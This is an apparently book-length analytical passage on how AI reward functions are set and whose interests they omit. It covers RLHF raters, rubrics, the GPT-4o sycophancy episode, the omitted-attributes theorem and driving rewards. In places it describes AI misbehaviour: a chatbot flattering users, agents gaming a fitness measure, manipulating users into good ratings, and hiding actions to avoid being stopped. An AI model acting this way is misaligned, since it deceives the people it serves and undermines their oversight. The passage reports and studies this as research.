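Even researchers whose subject is ethics often leave out whose ethics they used. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to make reinforcement learning agents behave ethically, most of them in small simulations. In one, an agent has to play a vegan version of *Pac-Man* without eating the ghosts. They sorted papers by who had decided what counts as ethical:

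| Whose ethics | Papers |
|---|---|
| Designer, developer or researcher | 4 |
| Human expert or demonstrator | 3 |
| Team of humans and machines | 3 |
| User of the algorithm | 2 |
| Cooperating human | 2 |

These 14 papers are a minority of those that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, a total they give as 62 in one place and 48 in another. Most of the algorithms came with no explicit statement of who decides right from wrong. The table also has no row for people who are affected by the system but don't design, teach or use it. Vishwanath and colleagues find the idea of letting users specify the ethics interesting, but they point out that it shifts responsibility from the developer to the user, who may find so much customisation troublesome.

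### From a rater's choice to a score

When developers derive a reward from people's choices, raters normally pick the better of two responses under detailed instructions on which styles and values to favour. The reward model, usually a modified copy of a language model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. If $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ are the two scores, training minimises the loss

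$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.31. A tie would give 0.69, and the same two scores in the wrong order would give 1.31, so training pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's. Lambert and colleagues print the formula with the two scores swapped. This must be a slip, since a reward model trained that way would learn to give higher scores to the answers people rejected.

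Only the gap between the scores matters. Under the statistical model behind the loss, a gap of $d$ predicts that a rater will pick the higher-scoring answer with probability $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, which is 73 percent for a gap of 1.

This is also how disagreement among raters gets reduced to one score. Suppose 100 raters compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and 73 choose the blunt one. No pair of scores fits every choice, but the average loss is smallest when the blunt answer scores $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99, higher. The gap would be the same if 27 raters always preferred gentleness or if all 100 wavered and chose bluntness 73 percent of the time. The standard reward model can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't receive the rater's identity.

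What happens to the 27 then depends on another number that researchers choose. When they train the chatbot on the reward, they usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, with a weight $\beta$. If both answers were equally likely at first, and training finds the exact optimum, the odds of the blunt answer against the gentle one become

$$\frac{p_{\text{blunt}}}{p_{\text{gentle}}} = e^{(r_{\text{blunt}} - r_{\text{gentle}})/\beta}$$

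At $\beta = 1$ the chatbot would be blunt 73 percent of the time, matching the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds in favour of the blunt answer are about 20,000 to one, so the chatbot would almost never give the gentle one. Developers commonly use values well below 1, so a modest majority among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in the chatbot.

Developers also usually discard how strongly people prefer an answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the method, describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used in early work to record the strength of raters' preferences. The developers then reduced each rating to a plain choice between answers, so someone who found an answer slightly clumsy counted as much as someone who found it insulting. Llama 2 was an exception, because Meta required a larger gap between the answers' scores when the preference was stronger.

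### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of a rater workforce. The raters compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. It screened them partly on how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and nearly three quarters were under 35.

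These contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time. To limit costs, only one person labelled most of the comparisons, so disagreements between raters rarely appeared in the data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the preferences of three groups: the contractors; the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases; and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up much of the data. They did not claim that any of these groups represented everyone the model would affect.

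Leading developers rarely publish anything comparable about their present raters, so most of the evidence comes from data firms and journalists. Lambert, describing the purchase from the buyer's side, says that the developer and the data firm agree on highly detailed instructions, and the firm's workers then deliver judgments in weekly batches. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and last six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. The raters therefore work for the data firm under the developer's rules, and may never speak to the researchers who use their judgments.

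The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) describes the work from the raters' side. GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had almost 2,000 "super raters", most of them in the United States and working in English. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters, which is more than data workers in Africa and South America typically earn. Raters complained of tight time limits and of tasks outside their knowledge, including medical ones. TechCrunch had reported in December 2024 that new guidelines told Gemini's raters not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

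Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, these raters test a product without directly setting its reward. Outsiders can't check this, because the same ratings could serve either purpose and only Google knows how it uses them.

Developers have moved towards specialists. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, had dismissed about 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators, most of them generalists, while announcing a tenfold expansion of its specialist tutors. A month later Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to train AI, said that it had more than 30,000 experts, paid them over $1.5 million a day in total and offered more than $85 an hour on average. If those figures are right, the average expert works a little over half an hour a day. The figures are Mercor's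 own claims from an announcement to investors, and other firms may pay far less. Still, the typical influential rater seems to be shifting from a contractor like those who worked on InstructGPT to a professional, such as a lawyer or doctor, who does the work as a side job.

### Rubrics, test environments and AI graders

Developers hire specialists largely to write rubrics. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The same format can also supply a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used it this way in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), although language models drafted their criteria with the help of reference answers.

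A rubric for the landlord's agent might give 5 points for citing the right clause of the lease, 3 for stating a deadline and −2 for rambling. A letter that does the first two without rambling earns all 8 points even if it doesn't mention that the tenant may appeal, because the property lawyer who wrote the rubric was thinking about what landlords need. A lawyer from a tenants' association would probably have included points for mentioning the appeal. Such an omission is easier to spot in a rubric than in a rater's hunch, as long as someone on the tenant's side gets to read the rubric.

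When a task has a checkable result, a program can replace the judge. Lambert notes that in mathematics, a developer can automatically label correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. He also gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but not whether the poem is good.

Agents need more elaborate tests, called environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop, with tasks and a checker that scores the result. For the task "get a refund for this order", the checker might look in the shop's database and give 1 if the refund is there and 0 if it isn't. An agent that gets the refund by lying to the support desk would then score the same as one that asks politely. Whoever writes the checker decides whether lying affects the score, and that person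 often works for an outside supplier. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Mechanize, a start-up in this market, was offering engineers salaries of $500,000 to build them. Buyers can inspect the environments, but the public normally can't.

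A language model can also do the judging. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a forerunner of Anthropic's present approach. They showed a model two responses, drew one of 16 written principles at random, and asked which response fit the principle better. They used the answers to train a reward model for harmlessness, while people continued to judge helpfulness. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) applies written rules more directly, by giving a grader the relevant safety rules and having it score each response against them.

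AI grading gives the written documents more influence, because a sentence can affect millions of scores without any human rater interpreting it. It also costs little and is fairly consistent. But the people who pick the grader and write its prompt influence how it interprets words like "fair" or "harmful", and a consistent grader repeats the same misreading every time, whereas forty contractors with different backgrounds would have made different mistakes. In Anthropic's case, Claude models also helped write the constitution, though Anthropic's staff chose what to keep, so earlier models have had some influence on both the rules and their application.

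### When users' ratings became a reward

Users also supply rewards, often without knowing it. A chatbot may show two answers and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures, and the company uses the one the customer picks for further training. Lambert notes that some applications use such data to train future models, while others use it only to compare existing ones.

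This difference can matter a lot, as OpenAI found after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, as one would expect from the weighted sum. Nobody had decided to reward flattery, but users tend to like agreeable answers, and the new signal gave their ratings more influence.

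The checks before release relied on similar evidence. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. This explanation comes from OpenAI, which published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so it remains unclear how much of the change that data caused.

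The rating buttons also left out people who weren't in the conversation, though accounts of the episode usually focus on users. If a user asks whether to cut off her sister and the chatbot encourages her, she may well press thumbs-up, but her sister has no way to rate the answer. Even completely honest ratings would have recorded only what the user thought.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want to give users a larger role in setting rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience and less from human judgments of their answers. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, profit, energy use or health data. Because a single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, they suggest a reward that adapts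 to each user.

The user would state a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network would combine measurements, perhaps heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, into one number, and the agent would learn to increase it. Occasionally the user would report how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the combination. If she was sleeping well but felt exhausted, it might give less weight to steps. A small amount of feedback from her would thus guide a large amount of learning from the measurements.

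Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would not work for powerful agents. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could raise it by strapping her tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing her to exercise. Asking her whether she is satisfied doesn't solve this, since a capable agent could pressure or manipulate her into giving good ratings. Byrnes argues that an adaptable reward doesn't help either. He imagines a system that can put different weights on 100 measurements, and argues that if every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, choosing among them cleverly would not prevent the danger.

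Developers can respond to a bad reward by stopping the agent, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for some time, but he thinks it would fail once an agent could foresee the interruption and plan around it, for example by hiding what it was doing. Silver is more hopeful. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system that responds to signs of human distress would change course as soon as its actions began to upset people, though he adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers.

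Neither side offers an experiment, and Byrnes admits that he had to guess at parts of a brief proposal. His claim that every combination is dangerous goes much further than his claim that each measurement can be gamed, and he supports it with examples and a challenge to produce a counterexample. He is more convincing on user feedback. The GPT-4o update involved no coercion, but feedback meant to show whether people were well served probably helped train the model to please them.

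Even if the scheme worked exactly as Silver and Sutton hope, it would not account for outsiders' interests, just as a car that adapts to its passenger's taste for speed does not. For example, a fitness agent could improve its user's heart rate by booking every free hour at the public tennis courts, which would keep her neighbours from playing. The method allows designers to add a measurement for the neighbours, but they would have to choose to do so and decide how much it should count against the user's goal.

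### What laboratories do not disclose

The public documents cover intentions much better than rewards. OpenAI states that the Model Spec is not a complete account of its training or of every internal policy distinction. In its GPT-4o post-mortem, the company named several reward signals, but only after something had gone wrong, and it did not give their weights. Outsiders therefore know that safety and popularity both count, but not how much of one the company would give up for the other.

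Less is known about the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers released all of their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent releases come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Developers release little partly because data firms' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. It is also unknown how much the latest models rely on human feedback and how much on AI feedback, so it is hard to judge how much the makeup of the rater workforce still matters.

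Lambert and colleagues also warn that a developer may reuse a private reward model to train its next chatbot, so a bias in the model could survive several generations of products. They recommend telling users which preferences a reward model was meant to learn and testing such models directly, for instance by comparing the scores of harmful and neutral texts.

Companies have some good reasons to keep details of their reward systems private. A published checker is easier to game, and a competitor could copy an expensive rubric. But a developer could report how many raters it used, where they lived, what they earned and how often they disagreed without revealing any prompts. OpenAI reported much of this, though not the pay, for InstructGPT in 2022, and also released its labelling instructions.

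## What training does to interests the reward leaves out

When a landlord uses an AI agent to write to a tenant, the agent may have been trained on a reward that leaves her out entirely. A laboratory, its raters and its rubric writers put that reward together. If it neither favors nor penalizes harming her, and the agent can raise its score by using up something she values, the agent will tend to do so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this must happen.

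### The omitted-attributes theorem

Their model contains one person and one agent, which they call the human and the robot. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each measuring an attribute that the human cares about. In their main example, the designer of a content recommender cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The model rests on five assumptions:

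- The human's utility, $U(s)$, is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor, $b_i$, below which it cannot fall.
- The reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers, but it covers only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$.
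- The robot keeps improving the world by the measure of the reward, until the reward approaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its floor. Every attribute uses resources, so while a missing one is above its floor, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources for an attribute that the reward covers. That raises the reward, so the robot does not stop until every missing attribute is at its floor.

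This doesn't yet prove that the human is worse off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the gains in the rewarded attributes might outweigh the losses. Their main theorem therefore adds a condition. For every level of utility $u$, however low, the possible states that give the human at least $u$ must form a compact set. This roughly means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than $u$. When this holds for every $u$, any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails for some $u$, the robot can push some incomplete reward as high as it will go while utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

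The proof of the main direction uses the same exchange as before. By compactness, some state has the highest reward among those that give the human utility of at least $u$. From that state, if the floor leaves room, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one. The reward is then higher than in any state with utility of at least $u$, so a robot that keeps raising the reward must end up in a state where the human's utility is below $u$.

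The condition typically holds when each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last, with the gain shrinking towards zero. In the recommender example, the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they rewarded.

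### Three villages and thirty units of water

In the model, every attribute matters to the same human, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to later work. But the mathematics does not depend on what the attributes are. If each attribute is the welfare of a separate group, and $U$ is their total welfare, the theorem covers a reward that counts some groups and omits others. The paper does not apply the theorem this way. The application matters because whoever sets the reward may now belong to a group that gains, unlike King Midas in the paper's opening example, who starved because of his own wish.

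Suppose villages A, B and C share 30 units of water equally, and each village's welfare is the square root of its share. An agent controls the water, and its reward counts only the welfare of A and B.

| Water for A, B and C | Rewarded total (A and B) | Welfare of C | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 9.49 |
| 12.5, 12.5, 5 | 7.07 | 2.24 | 9.31 |
| 14.5, 14.5, 1 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 8.62 |
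| 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 | 0.00 | 7.75 |

Anyone who watches only the rewarded total sees steady progress, from 6.32 to 7.75, while the true total falls from 9.49 to 7.75. Most of that fall comes late. The first five units taken from C give A and B more than half of their eventual gain but cause only about a tenth of the eventual fall in the true total. The last unit adds 0.13 to the reward and lowers C's contribution to the true total by 1.

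The effect of training also depends on the starting point. If C begins with 28 units and the others with one each, the true total starts at 7.29, rises to 9.49 when the shares are equal, and then falls to 7.75. Someone checking early would conclude that the agent is doing good, and they would be right until the shares are equal. Even at the end, the total is higher than at the start, although C has lost everything. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs C's loss against the others' gain.

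In this example the loss is limited because welfare cannot fall below zero. If welfare were instead the natural logarithm of each share, the theorem's more extreme result would apply. The true total would start at 6.91, drop to 0.81 when C had a hundredth of a unit, and keep falling without limit as C's share approached zero.

### When omitted interests survive

C suffers because the villages compete for the same water. If the reward covered the health of A and B, and the agent improved it by cleaning a river that all three villages drink from, C would benefit even though the reward ignores C's health. Similarly, an agent that writes a useful program for A and B can let C copy it at almost no cost. In both cases, more for one group doesn't leave less for the others. But C benefits only by accident, and it would lose its clean water if the agent found that filters on the taps of A and B cost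 less than cleaning the river.

Past data can hide this dependence on circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and the real goal does not show that maximising one will maximise the other. All three villages prosper in wet years, so the welfare of A and B might have tracked C's closely for decades. Once an agent starts moving a fixed supply of water between villages, their welfare and C's move in opposite directions. The paper also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimised, because the outcome depends on the measure, the choices open to the agent and the environment.

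The theorem also describes where optimisation leads eventually, whereas real training stops before then and may get stuck even earlier. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors in rewards by their effect on policy gradient methods, which gradually make higher-scoring outputs more likely. An error can do harm even if the bad output never gets the highest score, because a mediocre reward can stall training near a bad output the model already tends to produce. The effect of a mistaken reward therefore depends partly on what the model did before training. The theorem is a good reason to expect pressure on omitted interests wherever resources are contested, but we can't infer from it how quickly an agent will act on that pressure.

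### How a neutral formula leaves people out

Anyone who reads the formula can see that it omits the villagers of C. A reward can also leave people out while appearing to treat everyone equally. Suppose the traffic signal's reward penalizes waiting time for drivers and pedestrians, and the city gives both the same weight. Pedestrians can still lose out through each of the three kinds of feedback that Gilbert and colleagues distinguish in reinforcement learning.

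In control feedback, the agent reacts from moment to moment to what it observes, as a thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold. The agent cannot react to what it doesn't observe. Suppose the signal detects every car but detects pedestrians only when somebody presses a button. If twelve people wait for 40 seconds, it records 40 seconds of waiting instead of 480. Each pedestrian then counts a twelfth as much as a driver, although the formula weights them equally.

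Gilbert and colleagues warn that once an automated system dominates a setting, its sensors can become the main way of dealing with it, and public authorities may redesign the setting to suit the sensors. A city might put up fences to keep pedestrians where the traffic signal can detect them. They call this regulatory capture, the economists' term for when an authority ends up serving the industry it oversees.

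Behavioural feedback is the trial and error by which an agent changes its policy. The traffic signal tries different timings and keeps those that score best on the recorded measures. If long waits make some pedestrians give up and cross further down the road, the data don't distinguish them from people who never wanted to cross. The recorded waiting time therefore falls, and training favours the timings that made them wait.

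Exo-feedback, the change an agent causes in the world around it, works more slowly. After a few years of long waits, some residents may drive instead of walking, and a shop near the crossing may close. The signal then serves more drivers and fewer pedestrians, which makes favouring drivers look even more sensible. Pedestrian waiting times don't include the people who stopped walking.

A longer horizon can lead a system to consider some of these people. Gilbert and colleagues mention research on recommenders that plan far enough ahead to consider what keeps both video makers and viewers on a platform. But such a system considers the makers only insofar as their leaving would lower its reward. Planning further ahead could also help it recognise when a user is about to log off and show her something to keep her there. Her husband lies awake while she watches, but this may not affect watch time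 however far ahead the system plans.

### Updating the reward

Changing the reward when harm appears can come too late. In an extended version of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the reward, replace it or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first inspection. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

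The result is better if the robot lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for rewarded ones. The human can then reward the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources, wait briefly, inspect the world and choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves utility, as long as the robot works slowly enough relative to the inspections and the best attributes to reward remain clearly better than the rest. If the robot can also hold omitted attributes constant, the process converges to the best possible state when the human always rewards the attributes that give the most and the least utility per unit of resources.

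Suppose village A has 4 units of water, B has 10 and C has 16. An extra unit does the most good in A and the least in C. The setter rewards the welfare of A and C and holds B's share constant, so the agent moves six units from C to A. All three villages now have 10 units, and true total welfare rises from 9.16 to 9.49.

This works because the human in the model sees every attribute and wants all of them to be high. A setter who serves only A and B may never learn that C is depleted, or may learn it and change nothing. Somebody has to choose what to measure, how often to check and whose complaints are a reason to change the reward. Timing matters too, because making the traffic signal fairer will not reopen the shop once it has closed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the human's ability to adjust its reward.

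### Penalising side effects

Another reply is to make the agent pay for changing things that its reward does not mention. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the general form that earlier researchers used:

$$r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and reaching $s_{t+1}$. The state $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

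Suppose the penalty is $\beta d$, where $d$ is the number of units of water taken from C. Starting from equal shares, each unit moved to A and B adds about 0.16 to their welfare at first and about 0.13 near the end. If $\beta$ is above 0.16, the agent takes nothing, and if it is below 0.13, the agent takes everything. At $\beta = 0.14$, it takes about five and a half units. So the penalty can protect C completely, partly, or not at all, depending on the value somebody chose for $\beta$.

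Designers must also choose a baseline, which could be the state at the start, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, or the state that would result if it did nothing at the current step. If rain fills C's reservoir after the agent starts work, a penalty for any departure from the starting state gives the agent a reason to drain the extra water. Comparing the reservoir with how it would have been without the agent avoids this problem. Both baselines would still protect an existing unfair distribution. A penalty on all change also discourages improvements that everybody would welcome.

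Some methods don't need a list of things to protect because they measure the agent's own options. One penalises an agent for making states harder for it to reach. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that even randomly chosen rewards were enough to prevent side effects in some simple problems, which is encouraging because nobody had to specify what mattered. But other people's options can differ from the agent's. An agent that carries around the only key to a shared workshop can still get in, while everyone else is locked out.

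*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the agent's reason to influence certain things instead of penalising the influence. The paper calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, such as a user's political views. The training objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. A recommender would then get no credit for extra watch time gained by making someone's views more extreme.

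The views may still change as a side effect, so Farquhar and colleagues also need them to be stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable but do not prove it. The method also gives little protection to people whose welfare has no effect on the reward. The agent drains C's reservoir to supply A and B, and it never had an incentive to influence the welfare of C's people. Designers would have to restrict its use of the water. They also decide which parts of the world count as delicate and which default action to compare against.

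### Adding other people's welfare to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to reward the agent for how well others can do after it has finished. In the version that distinguishes between individuals, the reward becomes

$$r'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s' \end{cases}$$

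The agent's original reward is $r_1$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each $V^{(i)}_j$ is a guess at how much reward individual $i$ can expect to collect from the final state onward, and $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the guess is right. The inner sum estimates that individual's expected reward, and $\alpha_i$, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call a caring coefficient, sets how much that estimate counts.

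They tested several versions in small grid worlds. In a version where two agents act at the same time, each has to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key, build a box in a factory and leave. Every step costs a point. With the first agent's weight on its own reward fixed at 1, its behaviour depends on its weight for the other:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
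|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The method looks very attractive at the lowest threshold, where even a tiny concern for others is enough for the first agent to give up one point and save the second agent 90. But at the higher threshold the total stays at −58, and the weight on that concern only determines which agent has to wait.

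Helping one outsider can also hurt another. In a second experiment, three agents head for an exit, and one of them, the gardener, loses 20 points if anybody walks through its garden. When the acting agent gives no weight to the gardener's interests, it takes the shortcut through the garden. At a weight of 1 it walks around, and at a weight of 10 it spends 50 points on a fence. The fence forces the third agent to take a longer route, even though the acting agent weighs that agent's interests equally with its own.

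In another test, an agent had to leave a mailroom key where five other agents might find it. The designers gave all five an equal chance of needing the key. At a low weight on the others' access, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. At a higher weight, it chose a room open to four. It walked to the common area, which all five could use, only at the highest weight. The agents left out at the lower weights counted as much as the others, but giving them access did not add enough to outweigh the longer walk.

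All of these are simple simulations with known rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they did not solve how to get realistic estimates of other people's prospects, or how to compare individuals whose rewards are on different scales. They describe an earlier method, from *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), in which an agent estimates another's reward by imagining the two had swapped places. This method assumes the two share at least some rewards, so it would miss a need the agent does not have. The weights could also be negative, which would train an agent to harm the people on the list.

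A reward can include everyone and still give some people the wrong weight. If the water agent's reward is the welfare of A plus the welfare of B plus $\alpha$ times the welfare of C, the allocation that maximizes it gives C $\alpha^2$ times as much water as A or B. At half weight, C gets a quarter of A's share. At a tenth of the weight, C gets a hundredth of A's share, or about 0.15 units, and the setter could still truthfully report that the reward includes all three villages.

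*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection that Neth made in 2026 to the omitted-attributes theorem. Neth found the theorem insightful but argued that it covers too few kinds of proxy, since a reward can respond to every attribute and still simplify how they matter. Cross and colleagues derived a condition under which such a reward can also lead to catastrophe. In a simpler model, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings between them. It values three settings exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so it picks the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that such agents can pass an imperfect check, though not that training is likely to produce them. Based on their results, they favour designs that limit how hard an agent optimises. One such design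 picks from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best, though somebody would have to set that percentage as well as the reward.

A weighted sum can also rule out some compromises. Suppose one policy gives group X a benefit of 10 and group Y nothing, a second does the reverse, and a third gives each group 4. If the weights add up to 1, the higher-scoring one-sided policy always scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4, so no weights make the agent choose the compromise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, use this limitation to argue for keeping several rewards separate instead of adding them up early. An agent could then choose the policy that is best for the worse-off group (here, the compromise). Tossing a coin between the one-sided policies would give each group 5 on average, but one group would always end up with nothing.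 Separate rewards make the conflict easier to see, though someone still has to specify how the agent should resolve it.

Setters can also combine weights with fixed limits. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the model that maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare while keeping the harm to any individual or group within a set limit. The method assumes that the developer already knows each person's preferences and can express them as weights on a fixed list of features. For the villages, a rule that C must always have at least 8 units would keep the true total at 9.46, even if the reward gave C no weight. But somebody has to choose that minimum, and a fourth village that draws on the same river but that nobody has listed would have no weight and no minimum.

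## Four cases in which the people affected had no say

Even when a company publishes a reward, it can be hard to connect it to a particular harm. The villages that share water and the landlord's tenant are invented, so the effect of each reward on them is certain. In real cases, someone has to find out what the reward was, what happened, and whether a different reward would have changed the outcome. Researchers have made much more progress on this in some fields than in others.

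| Field | Who set the reward | What counted | Who had no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | University and company researchers | Mostly progress, time and collisions | Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers |
| Social media feeds | Staff at Facebook and Twitter | Predicted likes, comments and shares | People whom the posts discuss, and voters who don't use the platform |
| Ride-hailing | Staff at DiDi and Lyft | Fares and drivers' expected earnings | Drivers, and everyone else in the traffic |
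| Tests of hacking ability | The authors of a set of tasks, and OpenAI | Retrieving a piece of data | Hugging Face and its customers |

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driverless cars, nearly all in simulation. They examined ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers who had designed them. For each, they tried to work out how often a car could crash before it would earn more reward by staying parked.

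Their method compares three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it never moves. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip and $p$ the chance of arriving safely. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The solution for $p$ implies $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash. Adding half a trip for the one that ends in the crash, then multiplying by the route length, gives the distance per crash that is acceptable under the reward.

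Isele and colleagues published one of the ten rewards in 2018, for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 if it crashes, and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is about 20 metres long and takes four seconds.

- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and earns $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$.
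- A parked car runs into the 20-second time limit after 100 steps and earns $-1$.

The indifference point is therefore $p = 9.1/10.9$, about 0.83, or roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Adding the half crossing gives one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

Under the most cautious reward in the review, one crash every 1.02 kilometres is acceptable. Knox and colleagues compared this with an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of driving drunk. The reward's acceptable crash rate is 2,000 times as high as theirs. Many small bumps are never reported to the police, so the comparison is a little unfair to the cars, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. The intersection reward would need a crash penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to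 hold a car to the drunk teenagers' crash rate.

Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation were even worse, because they gave a higher total for driving off and being certain to crash halfway than for staying parked. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress adds 1 and the worst possible collision damage subtracts 0.00002, which cancels out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Another reward subtracts 100 for hitting a pedestrian, the same as for hitting another vehicle. It also subtracts 100 for every tenth of a second spent on the pavement, so the penalty for a full second there is ten times the penalty for hitting somebody.

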